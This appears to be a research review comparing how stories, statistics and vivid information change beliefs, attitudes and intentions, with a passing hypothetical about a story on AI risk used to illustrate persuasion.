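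*The effectiveness of narrative versus informational smoking education* (2017) followed 256 of these pupils through three rounds of questionnaires, with the booklets read in the second round. Beliefs about smoking became more negative after either booklet. But pupils who had read the story had a more positive attitude to smoking in the third round than in the first, the opposite of the booklet's aim. This fits the finding that stories are worse at changing attitudes, though informational booklets are not the same as statistics.

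### Is perceived risk a belief?

Someone who holds that statistics change beliefs and stories change intentions could respond to the hepatitis B experiment by arguing that perceived personal risk is not a belief in the relevant sense. A man who says his risk is "very high" may be reporting worry. If so, the story changed a feeling, which then changed the intention, as the matching explanation requires.

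Betsch and colleagues' results give this reply some support, because answers on their probability scales mainly followed the statistics, unlike answers to their risk question without numbers. The same reader's answers could therefore seem to confirm or contradict the split, depending on how the researcher phrased the question. Similarly, in a meta-analysis, stories will look better at changing beliefs if the analyst counts non-numerical risk ratings as beliefs, and statistics will look better if the analyst counts only percentages.

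Some of the advantage of statistics in changing beliefs may come from experiments in which the statistical message contained the answer. Someone who has just read that 5 percent of a group carries a virus can repeat that figure when asked to estimate the percentage, while someone who read a story without the figure has to guess. Repeating the figure shows that readers remember it and perhaps that they accept it, but they may not have drawn any conclusion from it. A fairer question would ask about something that neither message states, such as whether the virus deserves more public money than influenza.

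The meta-analysis's advice is also meant for health campaigns, which usually promote actions that benefit the reader, such as getting vaccinated. A story about one patient can show both the danger and how to avoid it. But voting for a carbon tax or writing to a representative does little for a person's own safety. If stories change intentions by making people feel personally at risk, as in the hepatitis B experiment, their advantage might be smaller for such actions.

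### Which half has better support

Choi and colleagues found that stories also had an advantage on intentions outside health, in environmental messages. A 2020 meta-analysis found that stories influenced intentions more than non-narrative messages did, but it found no difference on beliefs. The evidence against this advantage comes mainly from single experiments, including the Dutch ones and *Persuasiveness of Statistics and Patients' and Mothers' Narratives*, a trial with Japanese mothers. Adding a story to statistics about the human papillomavirus vaccine did not significantly change the mothers' attitudes or intentions. However, the mothers who got only statistics had the highest intentions to begin with, which would have made an effect of the story harder to detect.

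There is less evidence that statistics change beliefs more than stories do. Supporting that claim requires a difference in favor of statistics on a measure that isn't just a memory test. The 2020 meta-analysis found no such difference, although not all of its non-narrative messages were statistical. Stories clearly can change beliefs. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled experiments that compared a story with no story on the subject and found an effect of r = .17 on beliefs, close to the .19 for attitudes. This doesn't contradict Zebregs and colleagues, because statistics might have changed beliefs more. It does rule out the stronger claim, which people sometimes infer from their results, that stories affect feelings but not beliefs.

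Lee and Albarracín are similarly cautious about stories that correct false beliefs. They call the evidence inconclusive, partly because studies with positive results often compared the story with no correction at all. Some studies that found no effect used testimonials that may have been too short to absorb anyone.

So the claim about intentions is better supported, because separate groups of researchers have found the effect with different topics and comparison messages. The claim about beliefs is plausible for numerical beliefs and uncertain for others. O'Keefe and Hoeken's view that outcomes are interchangeable still counts against both. The choice between stories and statistics could be an exception, but 16 or fewer comparisons per outcome would be weak evidence of that.

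### The missing attitudes

People usually summarize the finding as statistics changing beliefs and stories changing intentions. This leaves out attitudes, which Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics also changed more than stories did. The summary is probably popular because it fits the familiar contrast between head and heart. Attitudes don't fit that contrast, since most people would expect a moving story to be especially good at making readers like or dislike something.

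The omission matters for anyone who wants to change opinions about a policy. A campaigner who wants the public to favour stricter rules on AI is trying to change an attitude, and according to the meta-analysis, a statistic is the better choice for that. Someone who read only the short version might choose a story instead.

The evidence on attitudes is also the least consistent. The 2020 meta-analysis favoured stories over non-narrative messages on attitudes, while Choi and colleagues found that statistics helped only under some conditions. In *The effects of narrative versus non-narrative information in school health education*, an experiment on alcohol, Zebregs and colleagues themselves expected the story to have the stronger effect on attitudes and intentions, and the non-narrative text to teach pupils more. They reasoned that people read stories for entertainment, identify with the characters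 and pay less attention to the attempt to persuade them. Comparing stories with non-narrative text might justify a different prediction from comparing them with statistics, because a non-narrative text need not contain any. But if stories make readers less alert to persuasion, they should do so whatever the other message is, so their advantage on attitudes should appear against statistics too.

*The effects of scientific messages and narratives about vaccination* reports one experiment. By itself, a story about a child who suffered a side effect significantly changed only views about policy, whereas an expert's statistics on safety produced stronger pro-vaccine responses. The two messages argued for opposite conclusions, so the experiment doesn't directly compare stories with statistics. The story's result fits slightly poorly with the idea that statistics change beliefs and stories change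 intentions, because views about policy are close to attitudes.

Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that stories can change opinions. *ARGUS* (2026) analysed 963,253 comments from online discussions in which people mark the replies that changed their minds. Comments that contained a story had 1.86 times the odds of earning that mark, after allowing for length and for differences between authors. If 4 in 100 comments without a story succeeded, about 7 in 100 with a story would. However, commenters chose whether to tell stories, and they may do so mostly on subjects where people are readier to change their minds. The comparison group also included every kind of comment without a story, so the result is only weak evidence about how stories compare with statistics.

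### From intention to behaviour

Even if stories reliably changed intentions more than statistics did, they might not change behaviour more. Freling and colleagues cite the hepatitis B experiment as evidence that personal accounts persuade people to change risky sexual behaviour. But the experiment measured perceived risk and the intention to get vaccinated, and some of the men who intended to go to a clinic presumably never went.

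Boeijinga (2018), in *A narrative approach to health promotion for Dutch truck drivers*, cites an estimate that people act on their health intentions about 53 percent of the time. *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices*, a meta-analysis of studies on what people eat, found a correlation of .45 between intention and behaviour. Differences in intention thus accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in behaviour, even for choices that most people can make on any day.

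The experiments that Sheeran and colleagues pooled show how much of an effect survives the step from intention to behaviour.

| What researchers changed | Effect on intention (d) | Effect on behaviour (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attitudes | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Norms | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Self-efficacy | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The loss is small for self-efficacy and about half for norms. If a story changes intentions by making readers confident that they can act, most of its effect may reach behaviour, but much of the effect may disappear if the story works by making them feel that others expect them to act. An experiment that records only intentions cannot distinguish these cases.

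Changing beliefs may achieve even less. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) reviewed meta-analyses of attempts to change behaviour. Among programmes aimed at individuals, those that targeted knowledge had the least impact, and those that targeted general attitudes were also near the bottom. A statistic that changes both knowledge and attitudes more than a story does could still lead to very little action.

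Suppose 1,000 people read a story about AI risk and 1,000 read a statistic, and 120 of the first group and 100 of the second say they will write to their representative. If 53 percent of those people in each group follow through, they will send about 64 and 53 letters, so the story's lead shrinks from 20 to about 11. The lead could be smaller still, because only the story persuaded the extra 20 people, and they may be less committed than people who would have written anyway.

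## How a story persuades

Researchers have proposed several explanations for how stories change people's opinions, and which one is right matters in practice. If stories work by absorbing people, a three-line anecdote will probably do little. If they work because people don't notice the attempt to persuade, a campaign group loses that advantage by printing its logo at the top of the page.

### The proposed routes

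Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, argued that stories persuade through transportation, which is absorption in a story with attention, feeling and imagery fixed on its events. Imagine someone reading a longer version of the story about Dan Whitlock, whose scheduling program ended up on a customer's servers. On their account, the story could change her mind like this:

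1. She pictures the warehouse, wonders what Dan will do, and stops noticing the room around her. She also loses touch with facts that don't fit the story, such as the security software that would normally block such a copy.
2. Because her attention is on the events, she does little counterarguing, meaning that she raises few objections as she reads. Green and Brock rely here on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory that people believe what they read by default and need effort to disbelieve it.
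3. The events feel a little like something she has lived through, and direct experience can form strong attitudes.
4. She comes to like Dan, so his experiences and beliefs have more influence on her.
5. She finishes the story and keeps a belief that it implied, for instance that a shutdown command may not stop a program.

By contrast, someone who thinks hard about an argument compares each claim with what she already knows, and whether she changes her mind depends on how good she finds the reasons.

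Stories can also persuade through identification, which is separate from transportation. According to *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a reader who identifies with a character temporarily loses awareness of herself and takes on the character's perspective and goals. This often happens together with transportation, but it doesn't have to. A reader could be gripped by Dan's story while thinking he is a fool.

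Emotion is part of transportation, but it might also persuade on its own. A frightened reader may take her fear as a sign that the danger is real, even if she was never absorbed in the story.

The last route to persuasion is hiding the story's aim. Stories usually reach people as entertainment and imply their lessons rather than state them, so the audience has little reason to start arguing. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, add that people may choose to watch a drama whose message they would have avoided in a speech. This route is distinct from absorption, since a dull story can hide its aim and a gripping charity film usually makes its aim obvious, but the two are easy to confuse because both predict less counterarguing.

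Researchers have since revised the first step of Green and Brock's account. Green and Appel describe attention as rising and falling during a story, with peaks at the suspenseful points. In one study they cite, people who were more transported also thought more about themselves and the real world, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they lose access to it. Green and Appel suggest that a story brings back memories consistent with it, which reinforce its message. If a reader's experience contradicts the story, she may become critical instead.

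### Green and Brock's experiments

Green and Brock measured transportation with 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". Readers rated each from 1 to 7, so total scores could range from 15 to 105.

In the first three experiments, with 97, 69 and 274 students, everyone read "Murder at the Mall", a true story adapted from a doctor's book about how people die. A psychiatric patient stabs a little girl called Katie to death while she is out shopping with an older sibling. The story implies that malls are dangerous and that psychiatric patients need supervision, though the book doesn't argue either point, so Green and Brock asked readers about these beliefs. They then split the readers into two halves by how transported they were. In all three experiments, the more transported half thought stabbings were more common (d = 0.3 to 0.4). That half also favoured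 tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, though less reliably.

These comparisons are correlational, because the students weren't assigned to be absorbed. People who already thought the world was violent may have found the story more gripping. To check this, Green and Brock asked 50 students for their beliefs five to nine weeks before the reading, and these beliefs did not predict transportation. Some readers may also have found the story more realistic, which could have made them both more absorbed and more willing to accept what it implied. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a study of 152 readers of a different story, transportation correlated with perceived realism.

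The second experiment also tested for counterarguing. After answering everything else, students went back through the story and circled any "false notes", meaning parts that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more transported half circled about 4 on average, and the other half about 11. This fits the theory, but the cause could run the other way, because a reader who noticed many false notes the first time through would have been less absorbed.

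The fourth experiment is the most informative because Green and Brock tried to change transportation directly. They used a short story about a starving boy and his dog, stranded on the ice, who refuse to kill each other for food and are rescued. Some students read it normally. Others had to look for words too hard for a ten-year-old, which should have made it harder to become absorbed in the story. A control group of 135 read an unrelated story or none. Everyone then rated statements about loyalty and friendship.

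| Group | Transportation (15 to 105) | Agreement with the story's beliefs (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read normally | 63.81 | 4.86 |
| Looked for hard words | 58.97 | 4.65 |
| No relevant story | n/a | 4.50 |

The story raised agreement by 0.36 among people who read it normally (d of about 0.6), but by only 0.15 among those who looked for hard words. The instruction to look for hard words lowered transportation by about five points and cut the story's effect by more than half.

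This is decent evidence for transportation, with two reservations. Looking for hard words may have affected more than students' absorption in the story. The students who did this made slightly more mistakes about the plot, and the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant when Green and Brock adjusted for those mistakes, although it remained significant when they adjusted for the thoughts that students listed. Some belief items were also very close to the plot, such as whether a starving dog stays loyal to its master, so agreement with them may be weak evidence that a story can change someone's politics.

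The experiments provide less evidence about identification. Readers who were more transported liked Katie and her sibling more, but liking a character is different from taking on her goals. In the third experiment, Green and Brock tested whether liking explained the link between transportation and beliefs, and it did for only one of the four belief measures.

### Labelling the story as fiction

Green and Brock also varied what they told readers about the story's origin. In the first experiment, they presented "Murder at the Mall" as either a newspaper report or a short story from a fiction magazine. In the third, some students read that it was a doctor's dream, published in the proceedings of a conference on dreams. The labels made no overall difference to transportation or beliefs.

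One explanation is that readers ignored the label. In the first experiment, 32 students gave the wrong source or said they didn't know it. So in the fourth experiment Green and Brock made students circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before they started, and told them the correct answer. Only 11 of 165 got it wrong afterwards, and the label still had no effect.

With about 80 people per label, though, the estimate is uncertain by a d of about 0.3 either way, so a true story could have a modest advantage that the experiment was too small to detect. The results among students who remembered the label look more like noise than a pattern. In the second experiment, those who read the newspaper version held stronger story-consistent beliefs on two measures, while in the first, those who read the fiction version did so on one.

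Readers can learn something about loyalty from an invented dog, so it makes sense that their beliefs about loyalty don't depend on whether a story is labeled fact or fiction. Ignoring the label is harder to justify for beliefs about how often people get stabbed, because an invented stabbing is no evidence about that. Appel and Richter (2007) note that no one has made a convincing case for a mental mechanism that keeps fictional information out of beliefs about the real world.

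### The size of the effect depends on the control

Braddock and Dillard's average correlations, .17 for beliefs and .19 for attitudes, are equivalent to d's of about 0.35 and 0.39. They come from 37 comparisons for beliefs and 40 for attitudes, with more than 7,000 participants in each set. But the control groups had no story on the subject, so the averages include any effect of hearing about the subject in any form.

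Shen, Sheer and Li (2015), in *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication*, used a harder comparison. They pooled 34 comparisons with 9,330 participants. They always used a control group that received a non-narrative message, even when a study also had a no-message control. The average effect was r = .063, or a d of about 0.13.

Going by these averages, only about a third of a story's apparent effect remains when the comparison group also gets a message. The rest would come from telling people about the subject in any form. This is a rough calculation, because Shen and colleagues covered only health and the two analyses pooled different experiments.

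Rahmani and colleagues made both comparisons in one meta-analysis of 77 experiments on radio drama, television and film. They report effects in standard deviations, like d.

| Outcome | Story compared with no message or an unrelated one | Story compared with a non-narrative message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All outcomes | 0.24 (0.14 to 0.33) | 0.23 (−0.13 to 0.60) |
| Beliefs | 0.32 (0.08 to 0.55) | 0.01 (−0.32 to 0.34) |
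| Attitudes | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.40) | 0.44 (−0.54 to 1.43) |
| Intentions | 0.30 (0.11 to 0.48) | 0.11 (−0.25 to 0.47) |
| Behaviour | 0.21 (0.01 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.16 to 0.44) |

For beliefs, intentions and behaviour, the story's advantage shrinks when the control group gets a message, as we'd expect. But the averages for all outcomes are nearly the same in both columns. The more likely reason is that the second column rests on only 14 comparisons, and the attitude figure, which raises the average, is so uncertain that we can learn almost nothing from it. The alternative, that non-narrative messages do nothing, is hard to believe. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that stories may be only slightly more persuasive than other messages.

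The setting may also matter. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 in the laboratory and 0.11 in field experiments, where the interval included zero. Shen and colleagues found a larger effect in the field (r = .115) than in the laboratory (r = .049), but they note that most of their field studies used stories tailored to the audience's culture, and most used video.

Shen and colleagues found that printed stories of 400 words or more had an average effect of r = .071, compared with .007 for shorter ones. This would be expected if stories persuade through transportation, because it's hard to become absorbed in a story of 73 words, the length of the shortest. But longer stories can also contain more information, and they may have been better written.

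All of these experiments measure the effect on people who are already reading or watching. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract an audience. If a film and a lecture each change their viewers' attitudes by 0.2, but five times as many people choose the film, the film produces five times as much total attitude change. None of the experiments they pooled compared the two forms while letting people choose whether to watch.

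### Stories in online debates

*ARGUS* studies comments from ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Seven students labeled 620 posts and comments, and the researchers trained a language model on these labels to score the full set of comments for how story-like they were. When a comment scored one standard deviation higher, its odds of changing the poster's mind were 1.57 times as high. Only about 11 comments in 1,000 succeeded, so an increase of one standard deviation would correspond to about 18 in 1,000.

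This figure, like the odds ratio for comments with and without a story, is correlational, because commenters chose what to write. Someone who posts that "be yourself" is useless advice invites personal stories, and may also be easier to persuade than someone who posts about tax policy. Two earlier studies of the same forum found weaker links between stories and persuasion. To measure the causal effect, researchers would have to write the same reply with and without its story and show each poster one version at random.

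The researchers also scored separate features of stories. Curiosity, which a text creates by leaving out something about past events, had the strongest link with success (odds ratio 1.82). The odds ratio was 1.16 for suspense and only 1.03 for clear characters who drive the action. If these links are causal, they fit transportation better than identification.

But the median comment on the forum has only 59 words, so it seems doubtful that many readers were transported. A story can also persuade by being evidence. In an example the researchers give, a commenter replied to the post that called the advice "be yourself" totally useless. He described how the advice, after several people had repeated it, finally improved his behaviour on dates. His story is a counterexample to the poster's claim, and the poster could accept it as one without being absorbed in the story.

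### Details that carry no evidence

Stories also contain details that provide no evidence. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) tested how such details affect learning. The 379 participants judged which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts or, in an abstract version, which of two urns someone was drawing balls from. In each of ten rounds, a clue pointed to the real thief with probability 0.45, to the other suspect with probability 0.30 and to neither with probability 0.25. Participants knew these probabilities and earned more for accurate answers.

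The correct way to learn from a clue is Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the clue if suspect A is guilty / probability of the clue if suspect B is guilty)

A clue that names A multiplies the odds by 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5. If the odds start even, one such clue makes A 60 percent likely to be guilty, and three raise that to 77 percent. A clue that names neither suspect multiplies the odds by 0.25 / 0.25 = 1, so it should not change anyone's answer.

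| Version | What participants saw in an uninformative round | Changed their answer | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story | A clue about neither suspect | 76% | 14 points |
| Story without empty clues | A message that there was no new information | 62% | 5 points |
| Urns | A white ball | 64% | 10 points |

In the story version, many participants went back to exactly 50 percent, even when the earlier clues strongly favoured one suspect. When the next real clue arrived, they tended to update from 50 percent, as if they had thrown the earlier evidence away. These resets almost disappeared when an explicit message replaced the empty clue in the same story.

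So a story can make people less sure of a conclusion that its evidence supports, which we wouldn't expect from any of the routes above. Albertazzi and colleagues suggest that people treat every detail in a story as a clue because the details seem to belong together. Their results only partly support this. Resets were somewhat more common with story clues than with white balls, but the difference was mostly not statistically significant. They also didn't test an urn version that explicitly told people there was no new information, so we can't tell how much of the problem comes from the story and how much from uninformative details in general. Ordinary readers also don't have to state a probability after every paragraph, and being asked again seems to be enough to make some people change their answer, since 62 percent did so even when told there was nothing new.

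### A reader who knows the aim

Suppose a reader of the Whitlock story knows from the start that an AI safety group commissioned it to win support for stricter rules. If stories persuaded only by hiding their aim, this one should persuade that reader no more than a leaflet would.

Labeling a story as fiction, as Green and Brock did, tells readers that the events didn't happen, but not that someone chose them to change readers' minds. The labels therefore don't show whether a story still persuades readers who know it is meant to. Green and Brock expected that knowledge to make a difference, remarking that people would be unlikely to suspend disbelief for an advertiser they knew to be making false claims.

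Readers on the lookout for manipulation might still be partly absorbed in a story. They are in a similar position to the students who looked for hard words, and the story kept about 40 percent of its effect on those students. With the more gripping "Murder at the Mall", several students said they tried to look for hard words but got caught up in the story. Knowing that a story aims to persuade would then reduce the effect of a mediocre story more than that of a good one.

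A story can also move people who know it is meant to persuade them, as charity appeals often do. Its value as evidence is easier to weaken. An invented case is no evidence of how often programs escape, and a real one is weaker evidence if the group picked it from hundreds. Either can still show how an escape might happen, for example because the program can read the manager's email. The reader can check that step for herself, whoever wrote the story.

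Some indirect evidence suggests that stories can still persuade people who know that someone is trying to persuade them. Posters on ChangeMyView know that every reply aims to change their minds, and more story-like replies still succeed more often, but these posters asked to be persuaded. Rahmani and colleagues found almost equal effects for dramas made to educate (0.23) and dramas made to entertain (0.24). But viewers may not have known which kind they were watching, and researchers tested the educational dramas more often in the field, where effects were smaller.

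A direct test would need four groups. Two would read the story, and two would read an argument for the same conclusion. In each pair, one group would first learn who wrote the text and why. Readers of the argument can see its aim anyway, so the disclosure should make little difference to them. If disclosure reduces the story's persuasive effect much more than the argument's, the story's advantage came largely from its hidden aim.

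## The claim that vivid information persuades more

Vividness is separate from the story form, so we can't infer from how stories work whether vividness itself persuades people. *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* (1984) described the belief that vividness persuades as common among marketing practitioners. The academic version comes from Nisbett and Ross, who claimed in their 1980 book *Human Inference* that vivid, concrete information influences people's conclusions and behaviour more than pallid, abstract statements do.

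### Nisbett and Ross's reasoning

Smith and Shaffer list the mechanisms that Nisbett and Ross proposed. Put in order, they make the following argument:

1. Vivid information attracts more attention.
2. People elaborate on it more, meaning that they connect it with other things they know.
3. They rehearse it more, by going over it again in their minds.
4. It therefore comes to mind more easily when they have to make a judgment.
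5. People judge partly by what comes to mind, so vivid information has more weight in the judgment.

*Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter from a handbook for CIA analysts, presents it as established that vivid information persuades more. Its example is a car buyer who overhears a stranger complaining about the stranger's Volvo. The complaint may affect the buyer as much as published statistics on repair costs, although it adds only one car to the sample. Suppose the statistics cover 900 cars with average repairs of $400 a year, and the stranger spent $4,000. Including the stranger's car raises the average by about $4. A buyer who rules out Volvos because of the complaint has given it far too much weight.

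The chapter's other main example is less convincing. Twenty years after the US Surgeon General linked smoking to cancer, doctors were more likely to smoke the further their specialty was from the lungs. The chapter's explanation is vivid personal experience, since all of the doctors knew the statistics. But a radiologist who examines lung X-rays every day has seen thousands of cases, and the number of cases could matter as well as their vividness. Smokers may also have avoided that specialty.

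The last step in the argument is the weakest, because people can remember a message well and still reject it. Someone who elaborates on a message may also think of more objections to it. Blondé and Girandola describe an experiment in which photographs made arguments easier to recall and also changed people's judgments, but a statistical analysis found that the improved recall did not explain the change in judgments. So even where vividness persuades people, it may not do so for the reason Nisbett and Ross gave.

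Their claim also covers two different situations. In one, someone like the car buyer weighs a vivid piece of evidence against a better but duller one. In the other, a writer makes a message more vivid without changing its content. Communicators mostly care about the second, but the best-known early evidence concerned people who gave one source of evidence too much weight.

### The course-choice experiment

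In 1977, Eugene Borgida and Nisbett published an experiment in which psychology students chose the courses they wanted to take later. One group read average ratings from hundreds of students who had taken the courses. Another group heard a few students talk about the courses in person, and a control group got no evaluations. The spoken recommendations influenced what students chose, while the averages had little effect.

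The averages were much better evidence of how good a course was. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 200 ratings has a standard error of about 0.07, compared with 0.58 for the average of three. But the students who heard the panel changed their plans more.

Nisbett and Ross would predict this, but the experiment doesn't isolate vividness. A student who hears three people in the same room can see that they are real, study the same subject and seem sensible. A table of averages shows her none of this, and she may wonder whether the hundreds of raters had tastes like hers. A person's advice is also harder to ignore than a number on a sheet.

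The panel also gave reasons. If a panellist says a course involves a lot of reading and few lectures, a student who likes reading can use that, but she can't tell from an average of 4.2 whether the course would suit her. So part of the panel's influence could have been reasonable. To isolate vividness, an experimenter would need the same panellists to make the same points, once in vivid language and once in plain.

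### Taylor and Thompson's review

In 1982, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the existing experiments and sorted them by how the researchers had made information vivid.

| What the experiments compared | Usual result |
| --- | --- |
| Concrete or colourful wording with plain wording | No difference |
| Text with pictures and text without them | No difference |
| Video with audio or print | Mixed |
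| First-hand experience with a second-hand account | No consistent advantage |
| Case histories with statistics | Case histories had more influence |

The mixed results for video probably come partly from how hard the messages were to understand. In a 1976 experiment by Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly, video was the most persuasive medium for an easy message, but print was the most persuasive for a difficult one. Readers could slow down or reread a hard passage, which viewers usually couldn't do.

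Case histories were the clear exception. In a 1980 experiment by Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett, for example, a single case changed people's opinions of a whole group. Taylor and Thompson doubted that vividness explained this effect, because a case history differs from a statistic in many other ways. If vividness were responsible, it should also have helped when researchers added it to messages that were otherwise the same, but it usually didn't.

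Taylor and Thompson concluded that the vividness effect was "weak if existent at all", but they limited this verdict to the effect as researchers had studied it so far, a qualification that people often leave out when quoting them. According to Blondé and Girandola, Taylor and Thompson blamed the mixed results mainly on the imprecise and varied ways researchers had manipulated vividness. Four years later, Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, described a similar pattern, in which vividness often had no effect on attitudes but sometimes improved or worsened them.

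Defenders of the vividness effect could reply that the vivid messages in these experiments weren't vivid enough. Smith and Shaffer accept that many of the manipulations were questionable, and that this objection is hard to rule out completely because a critic can always ask for a more vivid message. But they point out that it can't easily explain experiments in which the vivid message did significantly worse. If vividness always helps, a slightly vivid message should help a little rather than do harm.

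### Vividness and salience

Taylor and Thompson thought that laboratory experiments might miss an effect of vividness that exists in ordinary life. A participant in an experiment has only one message to look at and knows that she should read it. At home, the same message competes with other post, phone calls and television, and she might notice only a vivid version. An experiment that guarantees attention to both versions therefore removes the first step in Nisbett and Ross's argument, that vivid information attracts more attention.

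Taylor and Thompson distinguished vividness from salience. Vividness is a property of the information itself, while salience depends on how something compares with its surroundings and draws attention to it at the expense of other things. A handwritten envelope is salient in a pile of printed bills but not in a pile of handwritten letters.

The evidence that salience affects judgment was better. In a 1975 experiment by Taylor and Susan Fiske, people watched two actors have a conversation and judged that the one they were facing had more influence on it. Everyone heard the same words, and neither actor was more vivid than the other. The observers' seats determined which actor got most of their attention.

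If vivid information persuades by standing out, one vivid case in a dry report might have a large effect, while a report made up entirely of vivid cases would lose that advantage. Most vividness experiments couldn't detect this, because each participant saw only the vivid message or only the pallid one and had nothing to contrast it with.

Frey and Eagly tested the attention explanation in 1993, in experiments that Smith and Shaffer describe. Participants heard a vivid or a pallid recording. Some knew they were expected to listen, while others could attend to whatever they liked. Among those free to ignore the recording, the vivid version should have been more persuasive, but it was less so. The result surprised Frey and Eagly, and they got it again in a second experiment.

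These experiments count against the idea that vividness helps whenever people are free to choose whether to pay attention. But they don't fully reproduce daily life, because everyone was in the room while the recording played. A vivid leaflet that people read could be more persuasive than a dull one they throw away unread, even if its imagery distracts them from the argument.

### Judging a message persuasive

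Vividness has little effect in experiments, yet many people believe it makes information more persuasive. Taylor and Thompson suggested that people mistake other effects of vividness for persuasion. A vivid message is often more entertaining and easier to remember, so it is natural to assume that it also changes minds. People may also notice that case histories have more influence than statistics and attribute the difference to vividness.

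Collins, Taylor, Wood and Thompson tested a version of this idea in 1988, in two experiments that compared vivid messages with pallid ones. In both, people judged the vivid message to be more persuasive, but it didn't change their attitudes more than the pallid one did. Blondé and Girandola report that Collins and colleagues concluded that the effect of vividness is illusory.

Smith and Shaffer also cite this work as evidence that people remember vivid messages better. If that is right, Collins and colleagues found that vividness improved memory but not persuasion, which is a problem for the last step of Nisbett and Ross's argument.

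Their finding could explain why communicators keep believing that vividness persuades. Suppose a charity drafts a vivid leaflet and a plain one. The writer and her manager both find the vivid version more persuasive. They show both versions to 100 people, and 70 say the vivid one is more persuasive. The charity prints it, donations rise slightly for unrelated reasons, and everyone remembers the leaflet. The charity has checked only how persuasive the leaflet seems, and has never compared the opinions of people who read the vivid version with those of people who read the plain one.

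The conclusion that vividness has no real effect is probably too strong. When people are asked how persuasive a message is, they judge the message itself, so their answers depend heavily on how it is written. Their attitudes also depend on what they already thought, so any effect of vividness on attitudes is smaller and harder to detect. People might therefore be right that vividness helps but overestimate how much.

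### What failed

The experiments in Taylor and Thompson's review were mostly new tests of the general hypothesis that making a message more vivid will usually make it more persuasive. They used different topics, messages and ways of making a message vivid, and they failed to confirm the hypothesis. It would be misleading to say that the vividness effect failed to replicate, because that normally means researchers repeated a particular experiment with the same procedure and did not get the original result.

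If another team had repeated the course experiment and found that the panel had no influence, we would doubt Borgida and Nisbett's result. An experiment in which photographs add nothing to a pamphlet is no reason to doubt it, but is a reason not to cite the course experiment in support of putting photographs in pamphlets. *Beyond the obvious* still cites the course experiment to support the claim that vivid information has disproportionate weight in judgment, although it mentions Taylor and Thompson's review one sentence earlier.

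The failure to confirm the hypothesis also doesn't show that the average effect is zero. An experiment with 80 people in each group has only an even chance of detecting a d of 0.31, Blondé and Girandola's average for attitudes. A reviewer who considered such experiments one at a time, as Taylor and Thompson did, could easily think the effect was weak or unreliable.

Preregistered replications, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data, would help, but there don't seem to be any of Borgida and Nisbett's experiment or of Collins and colleagues'. The closest project is about whether unfamiliar facts seem true, not whether attitudes change. In *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons designed two large replications of a 2010 experiment in which people judged trivia statements more likely to be true when the wording was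 concrete.

### Video and text

Modern researchers have run much larger tests of video, a vivid medium that is closer to the senses than text. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* reports that people feel stronger emotion and engagement when they watch something than when they read the same information. If vividness had a large effect on persuasion, video should have a clear advantage.

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, ran two preregistered experiments with 7,609 Americans. The first used 48 political advertisements on subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage, and the second used 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each of three or four topics, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to watch the video, read a transcript that also described the important images, or get no information.

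They then asked whether the events in the clip had really happened and whether participants agreed with its main claim. For a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, the two questions were whether Sanders had said that public colleges should be free and whether public colleges should be free. The table shows the advantage of video over text in standard deviations, with 95 percent intervals.

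| Outcome | Political advertisements | Covid-19 clips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that the event happened | 0.26 (0.23 to 0.30) | 0.28 (0.23 to 0.33) |
| Agreement with the main claim | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | 0.11 (0.07 to 0.16) |
| Intention to share the message | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.10) | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) |
| Interest in learning more | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.04) | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) |
| Importance of the topic | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) | Not measured |

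An advantage of 0.08 means that if viewers and readers were paired at random, the viewer would agree more strongly in about 52 of 100 pairs. For belief that the event happened, the figure is about 57. Across all 72 clips, the largest effect on agreement was smaller than the smallest effect on belief that the event happened.

People's answers make sense if they treat footage as evidence. A recording of Sanders is better proof than a transcript that he said something, but it is no better as a reason to make college free. David Rand, one of the researchers, makes a similar point in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* using the example of a stain remover advertisement. A viewer can believe that the stain came out of the shirt and still not want to buy the product.

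The advantage of video that the paper's title calls "minimal" is large relative to the effect of the text, which was itself small. Compared with no information, reading the transcript increased agreement by 0.07 in the first experiment and 0.14 in the second. Adding the advantage of video brings the increases to about 0.15 and 0.25 for the clips. Video was therefore roughly twice as persuasive as text in the first experiment and 1.8 times in the second. That difference would be useful to a campaigner, even though both effects are small.

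However, this comparison may overstate video's advantage. A transcript with descriptions of the images is awkward to read, and Wittenberg and colleagues note that a proper article might have been more persuasive. The experiments also test only part of the vividness hypothesis. The transcript kept the clip's concrete details and emotional language, so the results show what sound and moving pictures add to words that may already be vivid.

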